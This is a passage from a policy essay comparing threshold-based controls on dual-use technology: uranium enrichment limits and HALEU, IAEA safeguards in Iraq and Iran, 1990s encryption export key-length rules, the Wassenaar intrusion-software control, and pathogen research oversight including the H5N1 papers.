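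The 20% enrichment threshold is therefore much more useful for classifying a batch of uranium than for measuring how close its owner is to a bomb. A country with its own centrifuges and a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel has already legally done about two thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, while a country that buys the same fuel and has no centrifuges cannot enrich it further.

### The dispute over HALEU

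Until recently, little uranium enriched to just under 20% existed outside research reactors, so few people needed to ask whether it could be used in weapons. Many new designs for power reactors would use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), the upper part of the LEU range, and most designers favour 19.75%. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, 2024) argued that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20% and that a single reactor might contain enough HALEU for a bomb. If so, a state could make a bomb from its reactor fuel without enriching it further. Kemp and colleagues warned that such countries "would be only days away from a bomb", which would leave other governments almost no chance to respond.

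They also tried to explain why regulators exempted uranium enriched below 20%, in any quantity, from the strictest security rules, even though the 1954 findings did not support this. The details remain classified, but research reactors held little material, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The industry representatives who shaped the early rules also expected plutonium to become the main reactor fuel, which would have made the extra risk from HALEU look trivial. Plutonium did not become the main fuel because uranium turned out to be more plentiful than geologists had predicted.

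Kemp and colleagues proposed limiting power reactor fuel to 10 to 12% enrichment, after a fresh review by experts from the US weapons laboratories. They also wanted large quantities of any richer fuel still in use to be protected like HEU and plutonium. The present security category for HALEU is meant to detect theft early, while the stricter one is meant to prevent it. This second proposal would make the rule depend on quantity again, as in Hafstad's memorandum.

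Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, replied that the estimate behind this warning applied a formula outside the conditions for which physicists derived it. They also thought that Kemp and colleagues had quoted J. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons theory at Los Alamos, too selectively. Mark had told Congress in 1984 that it was possible to imagine such a device on paper, but that the penalties were "quite tremendous". Kemp and colleagues had also written that a lower limit would have "only modest economic consequences" for many designs, citing the proceedings of a workshop on very small reactors. Cosgrove and Read answered that the smallest versions of some high-temperature reactors would become unviable, and that fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons, would become impossible or would have to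 use plutonium, which might well be worse for proliferation.

The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, also objected and was "unconvinced" that HALEU could cause a surge in proliferation (Salem, 2024, *ANS blasts Science over weaponizable HALEU story*).

Outsiders cannot settle how hard a HALEU weapon would be to build, because the evidence is secret, and both sides accept the case for a review by people who can see it. Cosgrove and Read object only to assuming in advance that the review will recommend a lower limit. The history favours Kemp and colleagues on one point, which is that Hafstad accepted material between 10 and 20% on condition that no country held much of it. A fleet of HALEU power reactors would break that condition however hard the weapon would be to build. The costs that Cosgrove and Read describe are also real, but they fall on reactors that companies mostly haven't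 built yet, and a limit costs less to impose before an industry depends on the fuel it forbids.

The main benefit of a lower limit would be to stop states and thieves without an enrichment plant from using fuel directly in a weapon. It would do less against a state with its own centrifuges. Based on the figures in the table, lowering the ceiling from 20% to 10% would raise the enrichment work remaining to reach weapons grade from about 10% of the total to about 17%.

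American policy was moving in the opposite direction when Kemp and colleagues wrote. The Department of Energy had offered up to $4 billion towards two demonstration reactors that would use tons of HALEU, and Congress had added $700 million for HALEU supplies and a further $2.72 billion for producing LEU, including HALEU. Britain had announced its own subsidy, and France was studying production. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had acknowledged in 2023 that HALEU might need additional security measures, but kept the boundary at 20%.

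### From declaration to inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, so that the agency can check that the material stays in peaceful use. The state first declares its material and the design of its facilities, and inspectors then visit to confirm that each facility matches its declared design.

The second step is accounting. The plant operator adds incoming material to the opening stock, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a physical count. Inspectors check the books and measure samples themselves. Some difference is normal, since material sticks to pipes and instruments are imperfect, but the allowance for error grows with the size of the plant. If a plant handles a hundred bombs' worth of material a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts are uncertain by about one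 bomb's worth.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If a container's seal is intact, inspectors do not have to measure its contents again, and a camera records whether anyone moved the container. Together they preserve what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera stops, inspectors must re-establish the inventory by measurement, even though the failure does not prove that anyone has taken material.

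Inspection effort depends on two sets of numbers, significant quantities and timeliness goals. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, 75 kg of uranium-235 in LEU, or 8 kg of plutonium. Timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should be able to detect the diversion of a significant quantity. The goal is one month for HEU and separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for LEU. The goal for uranium therefore drops from one year to one month at 20% enrichment, although uranium at 19.75% has received almost as much separative work as uranium at 20%.

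### Iraq and the problem of undeclared plants

All these steps begin with what the state has declared. Iraq was a member of the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material during the 1980s and found it in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret weapons programme that used several methods of enrichment. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, the research centre that inspectors had been visiting, in buildings they had no right to enter. In 1990 Iraq had also begun a crash effort to extract HEU from safeguarded research reactor fuel supplied by France and the Soviet Union, but the war interrupted it.

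Safeguards had confirmed that the declaration was correct, but not that it was complete. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and its research on the fuel cycle. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared facilities at short notice and take environmental samples, in which traces of uranium may reveal undisclosed enrichment. The protocol extends the checks from nuclear material to the capacity to produce it. But it is voluntary, so a state that wants to hide something can refuse to join.

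### Iran

Iran is the hardest test of the system, because for several years it openly moved towards weapon-grade material. A 2015 agreement with the major powers limited its enrichment to 3.67%. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, which it said was for medical isotopes. The IAEA says Iran is the only country without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to that level (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile verification*). The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, and Iran has always denied wanting a bomb.

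Iran's civilian needs offer some evidence against its explanation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June 2026 report on Iran, says the Tehran research reactor runs on fuel enriched to 20%. The power reactor at Bushehr uses Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). On 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, far more than isotope production would seem to require. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* describes it as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

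Up to that date the inspectors knew a great deal about the declared material but much less about Iran's capacity to make more. They were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily and had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. But in February 2021 Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol and a rule that required early notice of new facilities, and since then inspectors had not seen the workshops that make centrifuges.

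On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations over undeclared material and activities. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants and ended most of the monitoring. Iran suspended cooperation in July, an agreement on resuming inspections collapsed in November, and a second war began in February 2026.

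By the time of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, inspectors had returned to Bushehr but to none of the bombed facilities. They did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium (HEU) more than a year earlier. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in The Business Times article *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The Iranian news site Tabnak, in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), reasonably pointed out that this does not prove diversion either. Satellite pictures showed vehicles at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored much of its HEU, but satellites cannot measure enrichment inside the tunnels.

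Iran says it is keeping inspectors out because inspection has exposed it to attack. This bears on Vaynman and Volpe's argument that states can tolerate nuclear inspection because it reveals little else. Military action did follow IAEA findings twice within 18 months. That sequence does not show that anyone used inspectors' data to choose targets, but a government that expects its declared sites to be bombed has a motive not to declare them. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). States may therefore tolerate inspection of a niche technology only while they do not expect an attack on that technology.

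### The line against the four tests

The enrichment level is a good indicator of potential harm at the extremes and a weaker one between 10 and 20%. It also doesn't account for plutonium, another route to the bomb, which reactors make from uranium of any permitted level. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Enrichment controls must therefore be combined with controls on spent fuel and the plants that process it, which have no equally simple numerical limit.

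Beneficial uses of nuclear technology have fared well under the enrichment limit. Ordinary power stations never needed fuel enriched close to the limit, so it had little effect on them, and inspectors continued to visit Bushehr through a period of war. Verification is also cheap. The IAEA (2025) put the annual cost of applying the Additional Protocol in Iran and monitoring the 2015 agreement at €10.4 million. The restriction would hinder beneficial use more if governments lowered the limit and the reactors that need HALEU proved as valuable as their supporters hope.

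Iran did not cross the 20% line slowly, but inspectors could report each increase in the stock within months, which gave other governments time to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack. Once inspectors lost access, the limit became almost useless because nobody could take the measurement. The 20% figure has survived seventy years of technical change, with one long interruption, but some of the conditions behind it have weakened. Centrifuge plants are much smaller than the wartime separation plants at Oak Ridge, so they are easier to hide. Kemp and colleagues add that information and computer tools for weapon design have spread around the world, which makes controlling the material more important than before.

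### How much the line explains

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Few people would credit this mainly to the 20% limit on enrichment. From 1958 to 1978 the United States ignored that limit in its own exports and shipped tons of weapon-grade fuel to foreign research reactors, yet no known weapon came from it. Other restraints must have mattered a great deal, including the conditions attached to each sale and the customers' dependence on American protection. Iraq's crash programme shows that the fuel was still dangerous in the wrong hands.

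Scarcity is one of the stronger rival explanations, because a limit is much easier to maintain when most of the countries it binds are unable to break it. Kemp and colleagues attribute the safety of ordinary fuel partly to how few countries control the means to enrich it further. Most governments that signed the treaty could not have made HEU, and the few suppliers could refuse to sell them the equipment.

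Pressure from great powers also mattered. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to give up plans for extracting plutonium. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which ordered the country to stop certain nuclear activities and then imposed sanctions. The board reported Iran again in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with far more enriched uranium at stake. Russia and China voted against, and the council is unlikely to act, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Between the two reports to the council, the permanent members' willingness to act together had changed much more than the rules had.

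But these causes are hard to separate, because pressure and scarcity also depend on the distinction between peaceful and military uranium. Suppliers could agree to export reactor fuel and withhold weapon material only because they could tell the two apart. The 2015 agreement set a limit of 3.67% that inspectors could measure, and its negotiators would have had little to bargain over if peaceful and military uranium had been indistinguishable. Even the short-lived memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed in June 2026 provided for diluting the enriched stock under IAEA supervision, according to Tabnak. The best interpretation is that the distinction made a bargain possible, and that scarce equipment and outside pressure did most to keep states within it.

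Wider use of HALEU would test this reading. More countries would hold uranium enriched to near the 20% limit, and more would have a commercial reason to produce it themselves. The limit would then have to restrain states that have the means to exceed it, and scarcity would contribute much less to that restraint than it has so far.

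## The encryption record: key-length limits on exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A modern key is a string of bits, and an attacker can always try every possible key, which is called a brute-force attack. If the cipher has no other weakness, its strength depends on the number of possible keys, which doubles with each added bit. For most of the 1990s, the US government used key length to decide which encryption products companies could freely sell abroad, much as it used enrichment to decide which uranium needed the strictest controls.

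### What key length measures

Like enrichment, key length is a number that officials can check without knowing anyone's intentions. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested, describes how officials checked it. The State Department sent a company test data and a key, the company's product encrypted the data, and officials compared the result with the known answer. The product also had to prevent users from altering the cipher or running two permitted ciphers over the same data.

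A longer key protects a message better against every attacker, whatever the message contains. Encryption has no gap like the one between reactor fuel and weapon-grade uranium, since a bank needs a key at least as long as a drug trafficker's. The US government worried about losing the ability to read the messages of hostile states, terrorists and criminals. Limiting key length reduced that harm by making everyone's messages easier for both the government and thieves to read.

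The limit could still have let intelligence agencies read messages while keeping thieves out if the agencies had far more computing power. If an agency could test keys 1,000 times as fast as a criminal gang, a key that the agency could find in a day would take the gang almost three years. Since 1,000 is about 2 to the power of 10, the agency's advantage would be worth about ten bits of key length. But secrets often have to be kept for many years. The Council assumed that computers of a given price double in speed every 18 months, so after 15 years the gang could test keys as fast as the agency does now. No key length would keep a medical record from the gang for that long and still let the agency read it today.

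The same arithmetic applies to the two limits the government used, 40 bits and 56 bits. The longer key has 16 more bits, so it has 65,536 times as many possible values. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, then after 24 years trying every 56-bit key will cost what trying every 40-bit key cost at the start.

In practice they gave much less protection. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days on a single graphics computer costing $83,000. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for about $250,000. The second machine cost three times as much and had 65,536 times as many possible keys to search, yet it took less than a third of the time. Ordinary progress over those two and a half years would explain only about a threefold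 gain in speed. The comparison is rough because the ciphers differed, but most of the improvement came from using chips designed only to test keys. In 1996 the Council had expected 56-bit encryption to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded organisations could sustain an attack on it.

### From munition to retail product

According to the National Research Council, soldiers, diplomats and spies were the main users of advanced cryptography until the 1970s. American law therefore classed encryption as a munition, meaning it was "inherently military in character" whatever the buyer intended to do with it. Until 1983 every export needed its own licence from the State Department. These controls became harder to justify as civilian use grew, partly because the government had adopted a 56-bit cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for its unclassified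 data in the 1970s, and banks around the world came to rely on it.

In 1992 the government reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association that let companies export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys after a short review, under the more lenient rules for dual-use goods. The Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. The 20% limit on uranium enrichment also involved a compromise, but it began with advice from a weapons laboratory.

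In October 1996 the Clinton administration tried a different approach based on key recovery. In a key recovery system, a third party keeps a spare key so that police with a court order can decrypt a message without its owner's help. Companies could now export recoverable encryption of any key length. They could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they promised to develop a recoverable system within two years.

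Key recovery addressed the main weakness of a length limit, because it gave honest users full protection against thieves while letting the police decrypt their data. But a terrorist or a foreign government had no reason to choose a product whose spare key was held by Americans, and an honest company had to trust whoever held it. A store of spare keys would also attract thieves. Businesses and privacy groups objected on these grounds, and in 1998 the administration dropped the key-recovery condition. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* reproduces the new terms, under which 56-bit products needed one technical review and no recovery plan.

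The table shows the main stages, most of which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes in detail.

| Date | What companies could export without an individual munitions licence | What the line depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1983 | Nothing | Type of product |
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Key length |
| 1996 | 56-bit products with a promise of key recovery; recoverable products of any length | Key length and police access |
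| 1997 | Products of any length designed for financial transactions | Purpose |
| 1998 | 56-bit products with no such promise; any length for insurers, health bodies and, with limits on use, online merchants | Key length and user |
| January 2000 | Any length for almost all private users after a technical review | Destination, and whether the user was a government |

### Strong encryption for approved users

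Banks received special treatment throughout. Even under the munitions rules, products made only for banking could use encryption of any strength, because security officials accepted that the world's financial system needed it. The arrangement was simple while banks used dedicated equipment, but it became difficult when their customers began to use web browsers, because the same browser could connect to a bank or to anyone else.

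Server-Gated Cryptography, which Netscape called International Step-Up, was a solution to this problem. Every exported browser contained a strong 128-bit cipher but at first offered a website only the weak export ciphers. The website replied with its certificate, a file in which a recognised authority vouches for the site's identity. If the certificate carried a special mark, which authorities issued only to approved financial institutions, the browser restarted the negotiation and offered 128-bit encryption. A customer in Paris could therefore connect to a bank with strong encryption and to every other site with weak encryption.

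This restricted encryption by user instead of by product, which separated good from bad uses much better. Courts can order a bank to produce its records, so strong encryption between a bank and its customers kept thieves out without hiding much from investigators. Officials approved the bank rather than the customer, so two criminals could not use the system to talk privately to each other. Officials seem to have understood the value of a cooperative user. According to FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*, FBI director Louis Freeh described the banks' exemption from key recovery as a reward for their history of cooperation with law enforcement. The National Research Council had proposed a broader version, in which companies on an approved list could buy stronger products if they agreed to decrypt messages on lawful request.

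It was difficult to decide who else deserved approval. One multinational company told the Council about a break-in at a customer support office in China, where intruders copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had hampered this because a Chinese company owned the site. Insurers, health organisations and online merchants had similar claims to protection, and the government extended approval to them in 1998. As more commerce moved onto the internet, almost any business could say that it handled payments or confidential records.

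The rules of January 2000 made Server-Gated Cryptography redundant by allowing nearly every private user to have strong encryption. Browser makers stopped shipping weak export editions, and certificate authorities could sell the special certificates to anyone. Some authorities kept charging extra for these certificates long afterwards, although by then they mainly helped people keep using obsolete and insecure browsers.

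### Why the limits gave way

Critics' main argument against the controls was that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The count makes the alternatives look better than they were. The company had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products in an earlier version of its list, and the National Research Council found serious weaknesses in several just by reading their brochures and manuals. One British program accepted a single-character key. American products were not necessarily safer. A reviewer with no training in cryptography needed less than two hours to open files protected by four of eight popular American programs.

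Most buyers also wanted encryption built into a word processor or browser, and a government study had found no foreign general-purpose software that included it. In 1996, foreign products therefore threatened the controls but were not yet a proven substitute for American ones. In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, extended its restrictions to mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. This narrowed the gap between American and foreign controls, but the United States abandoned its own length limits about a year later.

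Companies complained about lost sales, but the losses were hard to measure because customers who rejected an American product seldom explained why, and because the value of a lost sale depended on whether one counted the encryption or the whole program. One trade group cited known losses of $160 million in 1993, while another claimed that $6 billion to $9 billion of annual revenue was at risk. The Council could not establish the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The political pressure was easier to measure, since a House bill to relax the controls gained 258 co-sponsors in 1999, more than half the chamber. Two committees rewrote the bill in ways that would have allowed strict controls, and it never became law, but while it was still pending that September, the administration announced that it would relax the controls itself.

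The courts also put pressure on the government. Officials treated publishing encryption code on the internet as an export, so Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, sued. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States*. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is protected speech, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs. In a related case, Phil Karn had challenged a decision that let him export a book of encryption code but not a diskette containing the same code. Officials argued that the diskette was easier to turn into a working cipher, but someone abroad could still type in the code from the book.

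The Bernstein case, often credited with ending the controls, did not produce a final judgment that forced officials to act. The appeals court withdrew its ruling in September 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case. The rules then changed, and in February 2000 the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code. Another appeals court also held that source code was protected speech, but only in April 2000, after the liberalisation. The litigation may still have persuaded officials that they would eventually lose.

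Electronic commerce is the remaining explanation. *With Encryption Once Again under threat*, a statement from the Washington think tank New America, says policymakers came to accept that strong encryption benefits the economy, security and civil liberties, and that this prepared the way for the internet's growth in the early 2000s. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2024) disputes that commerce needed strong encryption to grow, since online shopping was already booming by 1999. The correction is fair, because many Americans were then shopping online with the 40-bit edition of their browser, which they had chosen for its easier download.

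Commerce could evidently survive with weak encryption for a time, but businesses had good reasons to want it stronger. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break the 40-bit encryption on a sample order sent to Netscape's online shop, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

Lawful users' need for stronger encryption probably explains more than the other causes, because most of them depended on it. If lawful customers had been content with 40 bits, foreign suppliers would have been no threat and American companies would have had few sales to lose. The sequence of exemptions supports this reading. The government approved banks, insurers, hospitals and shops in turn because each needed the stronger encryption, and by the end the rule consisted largely of exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) reported that the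 new policy seemed to satisfy industry, although privacy groups remained worried about surveillance.

### What the delay achieved

The controls should be judged partly by how much they delayed the spread of strong encryption, since they were not expected to stop it permanently. Senior intelligence officials told the Council that they expected their access to decline in the long run. The Council identified delay as one of the policy's two main purposes, along with keeping the government informed about commercial encryption and giving it some influence over how the technology developed. The controls did achieve some delay. American companies accounted for more than half of the world's sales of information technology, and they sold little strong encryption abroad for most of the decade. The Council concluded that the effect on worldwide use was "nontrivial" and recommended relaxing the controls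 without abolishing them, partly to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

The controls did little against the most capable targets. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and some foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice. The controls mainly helped intelligence agencies monitor ordinary traffic. The agencies searched huge volumes of unencrypted messages for interesting ones, and the Council warned that this would become vastly harder if most people encrypted their messages, even with 40-bit keys. The controls therefore helped by delaying the widespread use of any encryption, as well as the use of strong encryption.

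It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Few people in the United States used encryption either, although any strength was legal there, which suggests that indifference also contributed. But the American market is a poor comparison, because the export rules affected it too. Most companies did not want to make two versions of a product, so they often sold the weaker one everywhere. Microsoft, for example, shipped a version of Windows worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default. The FBI told the Council that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption within the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the administration deliberately used export policy to influence domestic products, which it had no legal power to restrict.

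The value of the intelligence gained is secret, so nobody outside government can weigh it against the harm the limits caused. That harm included years of weaker protection for people whom no intelligence agency wanted to watch. Some products also lost harmless features. Kerberos mainly checked the identity of computer users, a function the rules exempted, but most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code to be safe, including the part that checked identities.

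### Weak ciphers left in the software

Some of the cost arrived fifteen years after the limits had gone. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on a cipher that both support. Software makers had added weak "export" modes to satisfy the 1990s rules, and many never removed them. Those modes used 512-bit public keys, the maximum that the 1992 conditions allowed for exchanging the secret key. (Public keys work differently and have to be much longer than the secret keys discussed so far, so 512 bits is weak.)

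In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let attackers exploit these forgotten modes. An attacker between a browser and a website could force the connection to use export-grade encryption, even though both supported much stronger encryption, and then break it and read or alter the traffic. The flaws affected major browsers and a substantial share of secure websites. Many of the people at risk were Americans, whom the export limits were never meant to cover.

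The regulations were only part of the cause. FREAK also depended on programming errors and Logjam on a weakness in how the two sides of a connection agreed on a cipher, and software makers could have deleted the old modes in 2000. Companies soon released repairs, and neither flaw is known to have led to widespread theft. But whenever a rule requires a product to include a weakness, later engineers have to find and remove it. When governments change a limit on uranium enrichment, no comparable defect remains in reactors.

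### The control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states tried to control another kind of software. Journalists and human rights groups had shown that European companies were selling spyware to repressive governments, which used it against dissidents. The new control covered tools for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. The definition was based on what the software does: it avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and it either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

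This accurately describes spyware, but it also describes much of the work of defending computers. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to write code that exploits it to prove it is real. Companies hire testers to break into their own networks with similar tools. Published research was exempt, but responsible researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker and wait for a repair before publishing. If the maker was in another country, that private report could count as an export of controlled technology, so the rule was most likely to obstruct researchers who took this precaution.

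The United States proposed its version in May 2015 and received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. Later that year, legal complications led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers would have demonstrated new flaws. The American government did not put its proposal into force and asked the other Wassenaar states for changes. In December 2017 the states agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed one part of the control on software by changing a broad reference to operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". Tools for creating or delivering intrusion software stayed on the list.

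The American rule that finally took effect in March 2022 relies much less on what the software does. A licence exception permits most exports of these tools to most countries, with tighter conditions for certain governments. Exporters lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's permission. The owner's permission distinguishes a security test from an unauthorised intrusion, so this condition matches the harm far more closely than the original definition did. It is also harder to check, since it depends on what the buyer will do later and what the seller knew.

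The control has had some effect on the companies that prompted it. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware maker based in Milan, which then had to seek approval for individual sales outside Europe. However, a list of controlled tools binds only companies in the countries that apply it. In 2021 the United States added the Israeli company NSO Group to its Entity List instead of relying on a technical definition. The European Union's export regulation of the same year also covers unlisted surveillance products if their maker has learned that a buyer may intend to use them for repression or serious human rights abuses.

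Encryption remains on the American dual-use list in 2026, and specially designed military encryption is still a munition. The list still defines a controlled cipher as one with a key longer than 56 bits, but ordinary browsers use at least 128, so the threshold now excludes almost nothing. The restrictions that matter depend on other facts, such as whether the product is on general sale, whether the buyer is a government, and whether the destination is one of the few countries under the tightest controls (Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria). A 2021 change removed the duty to notify the government before publishing most encryption source code, whereas Bernstein had once needed a licence to publish his.

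## The pathogen research record: lists, experiment categories and funding rules

Much of what governments want to control in pathogen research is knowledge, whereas enriched uranium and encryption software are products that a company can sell or withhold. A virologist who learns how an animal virus might begin to spread between people helps surveillance laboratories know what to look for and vaccine makers decide which strains to prepare for first. A hostile reader can use the same finding to learn what to aim for. Redesigning the experiment can't remove the danger, because the benefit depends on the same finding.

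Such an experiment may also create a virus that could escape by accident. Better laboratories and training reduce that risk, but not the risk that someone will misuse the published result. Much of the disagreement over these rules arises because people are worried about different risks.

### Three markers for dangerous research

The US select agent rules define what they restrict by a list of several dozen pathogens and toxins. Congress began restricting transfers of these agents in 1996, after a man with far-right connections obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and extended the rules to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001. A laboratory that holds a listed agent must register, admit inspectors and put its staff through FBI background checks.

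Like the chemical treaty's schedules, the select agent list restricts only what it names. The natural virus that causes COVID-19 is not on it, although laboratory hybrids of that virus with the 2003 SARS virus are. Listing the natural virus would have burdened thousands of laboratories working on vaccines and treatments during the pandemic. Background checks also have limits. The FBI concluded that a scientist with authorised access at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters, but he died before any trial.

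Lists also obstruct useful work, because they cover every experiment on an agent, including vaccine research. Dias and colleagues (2010) studied published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the rules tightened. The field grew, but the money spent per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. Rapid growth in funding after 2001 may explain some of that increase.

In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed a different marker, the type of experiment. The Fink report named seven categories that deserved review before work began: making a vaccine ineffective, conferring resistance to useful drugs, increasing a pathogen's virulence, increasing its transmissibility, altering the range of hosts it infects, helping it evade detection, and enabling its use as a weapon.

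These categories apply to any microbe, so they cover agents that no list includes, but they also cover a lot of ordinary science. Microbiologists routinely give harmless laboratory bacteria resistance to an antibiotic to track altered cells, and developers of a new drug need to know how easily resistance to it will arise. The categories are least effective when an experiment has an unexpected result. The Australian team that accidentally made a lethal poxvirus in 2001 was trying to control mice, and a reviewer of its proposal might have seen no reason to object.

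In 2012 the US government combined the two markers in its policy on "dual use research of concern", which applied only to work that involved one of 15 listed agents and was expected to have one of seven listed effects. Requiring both conditions reduced the number of harmless projects under review, but the policy missed everything that either marker alone would have missed.

In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a marker based on expected outcome. Its rules covered research that officials could reasonably anticipate would create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning a pathogen with enhanced virulence or transmissibility that was likely to be both highly virulent and highly transmissible among people. This definition came closest to the harm people feared, and it did not cover most of microbiology. But it relied on a forecast by scientists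 and officials who wanted the research to go ahead.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, awarded a grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. NIH decided that the work fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that the viruses could infect humans. In one experiment, however, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those given the original, which was one of the effects the definition was meant to cover. NIH later called this result unexpected. It also said that the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.

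### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as substitutes for people. NIH had funded both projects. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, considered the research only after it was complete and the papers had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*.

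In advice made public that December, the board asked the journals to print the general conclusions but withhold the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials would give the full papers to people who needed them for public health. This would have separated good uses from bad ones according to who the user was, as the browser certificates of the 1990s did for banks. But the recipients would have included laboratories in many countries, and nobody had a system for choosing them, binding them to secrecy or stopping leaks. American export and public records laws complicated the plan further.

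In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revised papers explained that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than early accounts had suggested, and members had heard more about the value of the findings for surveillance. The lack of a workable way to share a redacted paper also influenced the decision. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his manuscript to the journal. He applied under protest and received one.

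Supporters argued that the research was worth its risks because a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such experiments, disputes this in *The Fauci factor* (2026). He complains that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand, and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. A coronavirus caused the next pandemic after the H5N1 papers. This record is strong evidence against the claim that such work can forecast pandemics, but weaker evidence against its more modest use in surveillance, where laboratories check new H5N1 samples for changes that these and similar experiments identified.

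### From the pause of 2014 to the order of 2025

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more transmissible between them. The pause halted 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS work was meant to produce animals for testing drugs and vaccines, so the pause had stopped research that its designers wanted to continue.

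The 2017 framework ended the pause. By early 2023 the health department had reviewed only three projects under it, including new flu research by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories, which it approved. The advisory board then recommended widening the definition to include moderately dangerous pathogens. More than 150 virologists responded in *Virology under the Microscope* (2023) that experiments of this kind had been essential to vaccines and treatments and that hasty new restrictions would leave the world less prepared.

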